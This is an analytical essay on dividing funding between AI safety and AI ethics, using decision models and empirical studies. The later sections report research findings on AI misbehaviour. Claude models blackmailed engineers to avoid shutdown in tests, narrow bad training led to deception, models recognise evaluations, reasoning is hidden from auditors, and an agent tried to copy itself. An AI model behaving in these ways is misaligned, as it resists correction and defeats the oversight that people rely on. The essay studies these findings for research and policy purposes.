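A funder who acts on a single probability has no reason to split the money just because she is uncertain. Under minimax regret, deep uncertainty is itself a reason to fund both fields, even if returns are constant.

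The methods give more similar results when returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, the safety share is 56 percent using the plain average, 15 percent using logarithmic pooling, and 72 percent using minimax regret without probabilities. Both fields get funding under all three methods, but ethics gets more under logarithmic pooling and safety gets more under the other two.

The rules that use experts' estimates also agree whenever all the credible estimates fall on the same side of 10 percent. With constant returns, averaging, pooling and minimax regret across the estimates would all give the whole budget to ethics if every estimate were below 10 percent, and to safety if every estimate were above it. So a funder who can't settle on a value for *p* may still be able to decide if she can rule out the estimates on one side of the threshold. The threshold depends on how much she thinks safety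 work can achieve. If a unit of safety work were worth 500 instead of 50, the threshold would be 1 percent, and many more of the experts' estimates would favor safety.

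## Does attention to AI safety take attention away from present harms?

In the model used so far, money for AI safety has no effect on other people's work on AI ethics. But many people in AI ethics say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI already does. If so, safety work has a downside that the model omits, and the safety share should be lower. Experiments on the public have found little sign of this effect. The evidence about governments, which have less attention to spare, is thinner and more mixed.

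### The distraction argument

Complaints about distraction surged after the two open letters of spring 2023, according to Häggström. People mostly made them in interviews and opinion pieces, without setting out the steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI, meaning mainly human extinction, has four effects. It increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
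2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. And companies respond to present harms that embarrass them. Google, for example, took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

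They also doubt the second premise, because more investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm. But they accept that there are some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want companies to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless.

One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their reply also doesn't address a simpler version of the argument that doesn't depend on any of the four effects. If a legislator has one free afternoon for AI and spends it on superintelligence, she hasn't spent it on biased hiring software, regardless of what executives and investors do. This version assumes only that her time for AI is limited and that she would otherwise have spent the afternoon on present harms rather than, say, tax policy.

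The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch has published the strongest recent argument that attention to AI safety takes attention away from present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present harms and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other. They think this stops happening when people value the prevention of extinction by counting endless future generations. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction then outweighs anything that affects only people alive today. This includes human rights violations, because people who reason this way treat them as harms that benefits elsewhere can cancel.

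Loi and colleagues add that this suits AI companies, whose profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Companies can therefore pay for safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for what their products do now. As an example of political influence, Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship program run by Open Philanthropy. In 2022 it placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

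Loi and colleagues are right about funders who count every possible future person. The running model gave a similar result when the stakes were set at 50 million instead of 50. But a funder who limits the stakes to 50 and puts *p* at 10 percent still gives ethics half her budget if returns are logarithmic. Their objection therefore applies to one way of valuing the future, which many safety funders don't need. The fellowship shows that safety donors had access to a senator's office, but not that Heinrich neglected present harms as a result. Swoboda and colleagues also think a company would be taking a risk if it warned of extinction to divert attention, since frightened voters and politicians are likely to want more regulation now.

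### Does the total grow?

As Häggström points out, whether ethics loses attention when safety gains it depends on how total attention changes. Ethics gains attention only if the total grows by more than safety's portion does. In the earlier example, total public attention rose from ten units to fourteen, with safety gaining three units and ethics one. If the total had risen only to twelve and safety had still gained three, ethics would have lost one unit. If the total had stayed at ten, ethics would have lost three.

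In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) argued that the two kinds of work compete for media attention, but much less for funding or researchers. She thought both pools of funding were growing and barely overlapped, because donors such as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy wanted to make advanced AI safe and would have been unlikely to fund work on present problems instead. She thought the two fields also attracted different researchers, since someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms. She found most articles about superintelligence so alarmist that she would have been happy for journalists to write about today's AI instead.

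Her claim about funding is still fairly accurate, since charitable money for both fields has grown. Her claim about researchers was stronger in 2018, when safety was a very small field. About half of the people who publish regularly on safety or ethics have now written on both, so a well-paid safety job could easily attract someone who would otherwise have worked on ethics.

The running model can include this kind of crowding out. Suppose each dollar spent on safety displaces *c* dollars' worth of ethics work elsewhere. With constant returns, a unit of safety work is then worth 50*p* − 5*c*, and the funder should choose safety only if *p* is above 10 percent × (1 + *c*). The threshold rises from 10 to 12 percent if each safety dollar displaces 20 cents' worth of ethics work, and to 20 percent if it displaces a full dollar's worth.

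If returns are logarithmic and the lost work counts as a cut in the ethics budget, the best safety share is its earlier value divided by 1 + *c*. When *p* is 10 percent, that share falls from 50 percent to 42 percent if *c* is 0.2, and to 25 percent if *c* is 1. Safety still gets money in both cases, so people who accept the distraction argument need a further reason to give it nothing.

The value of *c* probably varies widely between projects. A grant to study whether models deceive their users gets few headlines, so it is unlikely to distract the public, but an advertising campaign about extinction might. A funder worried about distraction could therefore fund the research but not the campaign, although the research might draw some staff away from ethics.

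### Experiments on public opinion

The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

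In each study, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short text below it. Another group read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups.

Depending on the study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. Asterisks mark results that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

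| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
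| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't make people think AI was less capable of immediate harm, and in Study 1 they made people think it was more capable. In Study 3, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated the impact of the two about equally.

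Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction argument. After the correction, its P-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Study 3 found no such fall. Judging by its uncorrected P-value, any true fall among its participants was probably no larger than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But the tests differed in that Study 3 included no Britons and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one of each kind.

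The article's title therefore makes a stronger claim than its results support. Hoes and Gilardi repeat that claim in their introduction and discussion, but in their results they report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes is also more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

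A rating scale is also a weak test of competition for attention, because participants can give every harm a ten, while a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Participants were also asked to rank risks and to sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the article reports only the ratings. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effects may come from reading about AI at all, regardless of what the headlines said.

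A survey taken right after people read five headlines also can't show what years of coverage do, or how journalists, officials and foundations react. But the experiments suggest that hearing about extinction is unlikely to make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. Anyone who still thinks AI safety distracts from present harms would need to explain how this happens without that change of opinion, for example because lawmakers have limited time.

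In 2023, Friedrich tested the same idea on 82 students for a four-week course project. Students who answered questions about AI safety first were more supportive of policies against AI bias, and their concern about bias was no lower on any measure. Students who worried more about safety also tended to worry more about bias, with a correlation of 0.28. But with about 40 students in each group, the survey would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so it is only weak evidence against a modest distraction effect.

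### Searches, grants and newspapers

Erich Grunewald reviewed what happened to AI ethics after the warnings of spring 2023, and both Häggström and Swoboda et al. cite his review. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" went up, and prominent AI ethicists gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant.

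ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI topics, so Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. Most of the estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. More interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and for the linguist Emily Bender, a leading critic of AI hype. It was also associated with fewer searches for "copyright", a very broad term, and very slightly fewer for "AI ethics".

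Grunewald acknowledges that the estimates would be wrong if some other event had affected both kinds of search. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, concluded that people should argue about the size of the risks rather than about distraction, because agreement on the risks would end the quarrel. That is true if *p* is close to zero, since any attention to catastrophe is then wasted. But a funder who puts *p* at 10 percent still needs to know whether her safety grants harm AI ethics work.

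News coverage hasn't favored catastrophic risks either. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language news articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common category, followed by risks to legal rights. Existential risks came fifth out of six, ahead of only environmental ones. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. Their ranking also treats the whole period as one, so it can't show whether coverage of present harms dipped when the open letters came out.

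In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 pieces in Swedish opinion pages between 2000 and October 2023 that were really about AI. Of these, 31 focused on short-term risks, 11 focused on long-term risks and 32 did not focus on any risk. All three kinds became more frequent after the release of ChatGPT, but those on short-term risks increased the most. One of them, co-written by a member of the research team, argued that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems.

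An opinion page has limited space, so it is a better test of competition for attention than a survey. The extra pieces about AI presumably replaced pieces about other subjects, which is the growth in total attention to AI that Häggström had in mind. However, the sample is small, and one mathematician wrote 4 of the 11 long-term pieces.

### Lawmakers and official institutes

Arvind Narayanan thinks warnings of catastrophe are mistaken, and he used to believe they also distracted from present harms. In 2025, when Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said he had been wrong about the distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought events had shown neither that the warnings distract individuals nor that they distract the coalitions that lobby for policy. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since 2023, though they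 have generally been unwilling to work together. His conclusion deserves some weight because he had no stake in reaching it, but it is one observer's judgment, and he gave no count of laws or hearings.

The evidence on legislation consists mostly of examples. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. That year, members of Congress also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights and election interference.

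These examples show that politicians didn't forget about present harms, but they might have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. California's legislators, for example, spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. A better test would compare the number of bills and hours of committee work on each subject before and after spring 2023.

Politicians have also resisted talk of catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes how a British House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues found that politicians wrote three pieces about short-term risks, none about long-term risks, and nine that weren't about risk.

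The clearest example of displacement is the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects connected to catastrophe, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable for an international meeting, just as climate summits spend more time on global warming than on local air pollution.

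Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, seems at first to be another example. On February 14, 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes.

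In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected that the government had completely removed bias from the agency's focus. He said the government had earlier promised to use the agency to tackle a wider range of harms to people and society, and that it was now unclear who would deal with them.

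The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replied that little had changed. In a statement to lawmakers ten days after the announcement, he said that the institute's work had never centered on bias and that his department dealt with it elsewhere, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge program and the department's work on checking that AI systems are trustworthy (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kyle and Birtwistle could both be right, since the institute might have promised some work on bias without ever making it a priority.

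The change was bad for AI ethics, but fear of catastrophe doesn't explain it very well. The institute also got a new team to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Such images and AI-assisted fraud are present harms. The government seems to have put crime and national security ahead of fairness, and it took the word "safety" out of the institute's name at the same time. Kyle did mention that AI models themselves could become dangerous, so the institute kept its work on that risk.

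In 2023 and again in 2025, British officials justified leaving out present harms by saying that someone else was dealing with them. That is a good reason only if those others have the staff and money to do it. Kyle's statement gave no budget for either program he named, and the AI Security Institute has since become part of the Cabinet Office, so it is no longer in the department that was supposed to cover bias. To reduce the risk of displacing work on present harms, a donor who pays for safety work at a public institute can ask who is responsible for addressing those harms and how much they have to spend.

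### Does attention to present harms reduce concern about catastrophe?

Researchers have studied the reverse effect much less, perhaps because fewer people complain about it. Häggström expected to find both sides accusing each other of stealing attention, but found that nearly all the demands for the other side to step back came from AI ethics. Safety researchers rarely objected to ethicists' work, and were mainly annoyed when ethicists told them to stop talking about catastrophe.

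Friedrich's survey was also used to test for the reverse effect. Students who answered questions about AI bias first were no less concerned about AI safety than the others, but the sample was again too small to rule out a modest effect. Hoes and Gilardi have the data for a much better test, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms. Their article gives regression results only for the existential headlines, but the data are public, so others could run this test.

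The reverse effect might be stronger in politics than in surveys. Some people who worry about catastrophe complain that American politicians who dislike campaigns against bias now distrust anything called "AI safety". If they are right, the two fields can harm each other without competing for anyone's time, because opponents of one reject both.

In the running model, the case for safety would be stronger if ethics work displaced safety work. With constant returns, if each dollar of ethics work displaced 20 cents' worth of safety work, the threshold for choosing safety would fall from a *p* of 10 percent to about 8 percent. This drop is nearly as large as the rise to 12 percent when each dollar of safety work displaces 20 cents' worth of ethics work.

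## When does work on one help the other?

So far, the model has assumed that money for AI ethics does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. People who want the two fields to cooperate often disagree. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller call the fields "profoundly complementary", arguing that a truly safe system must be just and a just one must be controllable. They measured only co-authorship, so their data don't test this claim.

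The claim that ethics work helps safety could mean that ethics work produces some safety as a by-product (a spillover), or that safety work fails unless somebody also does the ethics work. Both are reasons for a funder to spend less directly on safety, but by different amounts.

### Spillovers

Suppose each dollar spent on ethics does as much for safety as 20 cents spent on safety directly. If *s* is the safety share and *e* is the ethics share, safety output is *s* + 0.2*e*. Since *e* is 1 − *s*, this equals 0.2 + 0.8*s*, and with logarithmic returns the funder wants to maximize

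50*p* ln(0.2 + 0.8*s*) + 5 ln(1 − *s*)

Moving a dollar from ethics to safety now buys only 80 cents' worth of extra safety, because the ethics dollar was already providing 20 cents' worth. The gain from moving the next dollar is 50*p* × 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8*s*), and the loss is 5/(1 − *s*). Setting them equal gives

*s* = (50*p* − 1.25) / (50*p* + 5)

When *p* is 10 percent, the best safety share falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. The funder still gets as much safety as before and a quarter more ethics work. If *p* is below 2.5 percent, she should not fund safety directly. With constant returns, the threshold for choosing safety rises from 10 to 12.5 percent.

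Money spent on ethics partly substitutes for money spent on safety here. It has already produced some of the easiest safety gains, so an additional dollar spent on safety achieves less.

Safety work can also help ethics. If each safety dollar did 20 cents' worth of ethics work and ethics did nothing for safety, the best safety share at a *p* of 10 percent would rise to 62.5 percent. If each helped the other by that much, the effects would cancel out and the share would stay at 50 percent. If each ethics dollar instead undid 20 cents' worth of safety work, the share would rise to 58 percent.

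### When safety work needs ethics work

Now suppose that safety output is *s*^0.7 × *e*^0.3. If either share is zero, so is the output. Spending 1 percent more on safety raises the output by about 0.7 percent, and spending 1 percent more on ethics raises it by about 0.3 percent. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the funder maximizes

35*p* ln(*s*) + (15*p* + 5) ln(1 − *s*)

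The 35*p* is 70 percent of the original 50*p*, and the other 15*p* now counts in favor of ethics. The best division is

*s* = 35*p* / (50*p* + 5) = 0.7 × 50*p* / (50*p* + 5)

| Probability of catastrophic AGI | No link | Spillover from ethics | Safety needs ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0% | 6% |
| 5% | 33% | 17% | 23% |
| 10% | 50% | 37.5% | 35% |
| 20% | 67% | 58% | 47% |
| 50% | 83% | 79% | 58% |
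| 100% | 91% | 89% | 64% |

When *p* is 10 percent, a funder hardly needs to know which kind of link exists, but at 50 percent she does. If she then assumes a spillover when safety work depends on ethics work, the loss is equivalent to a budget cut of about 10 percent. The opposite mistake is equivalent to a cut of about 7 percent.

Safety work's dependence on ethics work also matters if returns are constant. Suppose each unit of safety output is worth 50*p*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophic AGI, and each unit of ethics work is worth 5. If the fields are independent, the whole budget goes to one of them. If safety work needs ethics work, safety gets about 18 percent of the budget when *p* is 10 percent and about 66 percent when catastrophic AGI is certain.

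Economists would call the two kinds of work complements in producing safety, because an extra ethics dollar raises the output of the next safety dollar. With logarithmic returns, though, the extra ethics dollar also makes further safety output less valuable. The two effects cancel exactly, so the value of the next safety dollar doesn't change. Ethics gets more money in this model because it contributes to safety.

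### Telling the two apart

An experiment could distinguish a spillover from complementarity by comparing models trained to avoid present harms, models given safety training, models given both, and models given neither. Suppose models misbehave in 40 percent of tests with neither kind of training, 36 percent with only training against present harms, and 20 percent with only safety training. If the effects add up, models given both will misbehave in 16 percent, as the spillover model predicts. If the rate falls to 8 percent, each kind of training has made the other more effective. If training against present harms has no effect alone but makes safety training more effective, there is complementarity without spillover.

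The tests have to be hard. A misbehavior rate can't fall below zero, so two treatments that each nearly eliminate misbehavior on an easy test will look like substitutes even if they would strengthen each other on a harder one.

The best evidence comes from model training, where researchers can change one factor at a time. Whole fields are harder to compare because researchers can't randomly assign some countries to have a strong AI ethics community.

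### Does good behavior spread?

In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 percent.

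The researchers then got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text, using conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. For example, a user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the model still misbehaved in 19 percent of tests.

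The advice also improved the model's behavior on a broader audit. Training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior in audits the researchers had kept separate, so a developer who relied on that training could hide a problem without solving it.

This is hardly a spillover from AI ethics. Better advice helps today's users, but Anthropic's researchers chose these conversations to make Claude safer, and some were about evading oversight. A foundation that pays for an audit of hiring software can't expect the same effect. Kutasov and colleagues also don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

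An experiment at OpenAI is more relevant to present harms. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with training that rewarded fifteen traits, including fairness, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than one given the same amount of ordinary training. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

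In another run, the 5 percent consisted entirely of conversations about health. The model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on programming tasks. Bad health advice is a present harm, so this looks like a spillover from ethics work to safety. But the training rewarded beneficial behavior in general, and a model trained only to get medical facts right might not have become more honest about code. For the same reason, the first run doesn't show how fairness training would affect safety without the other fourteen traits.

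The size of the spillover is also unclear. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models on a large set of alignment tests, the average correlation between tests was only about 0.11. It would be much higher if one general tendency to behave well explained most of the results. There seems to be some shared tendency, but a model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on most others.

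### Does bad behavior spread?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then began to deceive people and give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

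Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) lists wrong medical advice and examples of cheating during training, and notes that harmless versions of such datasets don't cause comparable damage. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families and sizes, but researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

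Emergent misalignment gives a safety funder some reason to care about present harms. Someone who keeps dangerous medical advice out of training data protects patients, and may also prevent the model from becoming deceptive. However, researchers produced emergent misalignment by training models on concentrated bad data, so removing a few bad examples from a mostly sound dataset would probably achieve less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also mentions several ways to realign a model quickly, so preventing the problem is worth less than it would be if the damage were permanent.

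Different bad datasets also produce different kinds of misbehavior. A model that starts insulting people after bad training isn't necessarily more likely to resist being shut down. A single misalignment score would hide that difference, which is the one that matters most for catastrophic risk.

### When training doesn't carry over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment with much less encouraging results. Researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that made the right choice in difficult situations. They trained a second model on documents about AIs that made the wrong choice, and omitted this stage for a third. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code.

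The first model did best on questions much like the documents. In ordinary conversation, the first two models behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs even scored higher than the one trained on documents about good ones.

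This seems to conflict with work at Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent with stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution. But their documents explained why the AI acted as it did and described the character Anthropic wanted. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Both results could be right if such documents work mainly by making later safety training more effective.

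Another Anthropic project supports this explanation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models about a specification of how they should behave before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read. The first stage changed what the second achieved, as complementarity would predict, although both stages were safety work.

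Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The warning deserves weight because it comes from inside the company with the most encouraging results. A funder shouldn't assume that fixing a model's behavior toward today's users will also fix its behavior when it runs unsupervised for a week.

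For now, a developer has to train a model to find out which traits will spread, though better theory might eventually make this predictable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

### When one improvement makes another worse

Training can also improve one trait while worsening another. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Aaron Li and colleagues tested models before and after training on people's general preferences between answers. The models got better at recognizing immoral actions but became more prone to stereotypes, less truthful and more likely to reveal private information.

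Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite two other conflicts. The first is between two aims of AI ethics, because methods that make a model's language less toxic can bias it against marginalized groups. The second is between privacy, an aim of ethics, and robustness, an aim of safety. They cite a mathematical proof that a system is harder to train to be both private and robust than to be only one of them. They want researchers to study systematically how such safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

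Developers often use one AI to judge whether another has broken the rules, and long lists of rules can also make those judgments less reliable. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that encouraged a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin, a sleep aid, for a few weeks, without suggesting a doctor's visit. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the answer broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was asked about that rule alone. When the same rule was part of OpenAI's much longer rulebook, Claude found no violations.

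Every judge model tested became less consistent as the list of rules grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. So a company that added forty rules about fairness might weaken its enforcement of an existing rule against sabotage, even if no two rules conflicted. Clearer rules and extra training for the judge reduced the problem, and a developer could also check the most important rules one at a time.

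In the running model, this kind of damage is a negative spillover, which raises the best safety share. The evidence doesn't suggest that the average ethics dollar undoes as much as 20 cents' worth of safety work, and most ethics money isn't spent on training models. But a laboratory that adds fairness training should rerun its safety tests afterward, and one that adds safety training should rerun its fairness tests.

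### Will today's fixes work on AGI?

Ethics work on today's models helps prevent a catastrophe only if its results carry over to much more capable models. Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

One reason for doubt is that better models are harder to test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment one generation of models found realistic may look obviously artificial to the next. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently. The tests still have some value, since models that scored better on one of OpenAI's tests also tended to behave better in actual use.

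Another reason is that a model's written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This will leave less information for auditors who read that reasoning to find out why a model rejected a job applicant, and for safety researchers who read it to catch a model planning sabotage.

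If there is an even chance that the safety gains from ethics work will disappear before AGI arrives, the best safety share at a *p* of 10 percent is about 45 percent, compared with 37.5 percent if the gains are sure to last. The same doubt applies to safety research on today's models. If half of that research became useless too, direct safety grants would be worth less, and the best safety share would fall.

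### Shared tools

Interpretability has long seemed the most promising tool for both fields. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers hoped to find the circuits inside a model that caused dishonesty, false statements or bias, and then redesign them. After a breakthrough in 2023, they labeled combinations of artificial neurons with the concepts those combinations seemed to represent, but many of the labels turned out to be wrong or vague. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked at least as well as using the labeled combinations.

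The leading interpretability teams have since become more practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from reverse-engineering models and now works directly on problems that matter for a good outcome from AGI. Anthropic's team now does what Lindsey calls present-day safety work, such as finding out why its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

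Safety work on present-day systems doesn't always serve AI ethics. An investigation into why an agent hid its actions may do nothing for someone whom a model wrongly refused a loan. But the same techniques can be useful to both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers use autoencoders, a tool for finding patterns inside a model, to study bias, while safety researchers use them to look for concepts people can understand. Ethics researchers have been slower to adopt circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a model work together. Any spillover from these newer techniques would go mainly from safety to ethics, which would be a reason to give safety more money and attention.

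The two fields share auditing more evenly. Ethics researchers developed checks for bias and standard documents that describe a model or its training data. Safety researchers have developed similar methods, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Both groups struggle to show that a test measures what it is meant to. A fairness benchmark may come with no definition of fairness, and a probe meant to detect when a model believes a statement may detect only the word "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the 163 papers that engaged with the other field in some way. About three quarters of those from each field raised concerns about what counts as good evidence of safety.

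A funder could help both fields by paying for research on what makes a test valid. A single audit is less likely to help both, because the fields test for different things. Testing whether software ranks women below equally qualified men takes a set of job applications and some statistics, while testing whether an agent would disable its own monitoring takes a secure copy of the agent and weeks of engineering. The right to inspect a company's models would help both auditors, but the results of one audit might be useless to the other.

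Incident reporting may be the best example of how ethics and safety work can help each other. Safety researchers who know how to examine a model can't explain incidents that nobody reports, and the complaints that victims' groups collect don't prevent the next incident unless someone can work out the cause. But the reporting system has to cover both fields' incidents. One designed for complaints about discrimination may have no place for an engineer to report that an agent tried and failed to copy itself, because there was no victim.

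So far, fewer ethics papers than one might expect have discussed how the public could oversee AI companies, including through audits and incident reports. Among the papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields, only 1 of the 21 from ethics did, compared with 13 of the 38 from safety.

### Regulators and liability

Institutions built to address present harms could also help with catastrophic ones. A regulator that enforces rules against biased software needs technical staff, the power to demand documents and some experience with companies that mislead it. These would also be useful if the regulator later had to decide whether a dangerous model could be released, and they would be hard to acquire in a few months.

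It also takes time. Suppose a new regulator needs five years to become competent. If AGI arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year, the regulator has a 61 percent chance of being ready first. At a rate of 0.3, the chance is 22 percent. If the 20-cent spillover depends on the regulator being ready, the best safety share at a *p* of 10 percent is about 44 percent at the lower rate and 48 percent at the higher one. Someone who expects AGI within a few years can expect very little help from institutions that don't exist yet.

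Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers mostly see governance as a way to hold someone liable for harm, while safety researchers focus on making systems technically reliable. These aims support each other when a company tests its systems more carefully because it has to pay for accidents.

But liability works badly for the largest disasters. If a company is worth $500 billion and its model does $10 trillion of damage, the company can pay for at most 5 percent of it. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the disaster, however strict the law is. If everyone is dead, no court can award damages. Liability for present harms helps prevent catastrophe only if the same precautions prevent both, as better security on an agent's access to other computers might. Precautions that matter only in a catastrophe need rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

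Safety and ethics researchers sometimes want institutions to do opposite things. Many safety researchers want tight control over a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that criminals can't copy and modify it. Many ethics researchers worry more that a few companies will control the technology and that poorer users won't be able to afford it. A regulator can't require a company both to publish a model's weights and to keep them secret, but it could set different rules depending on how capable the model is.

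### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

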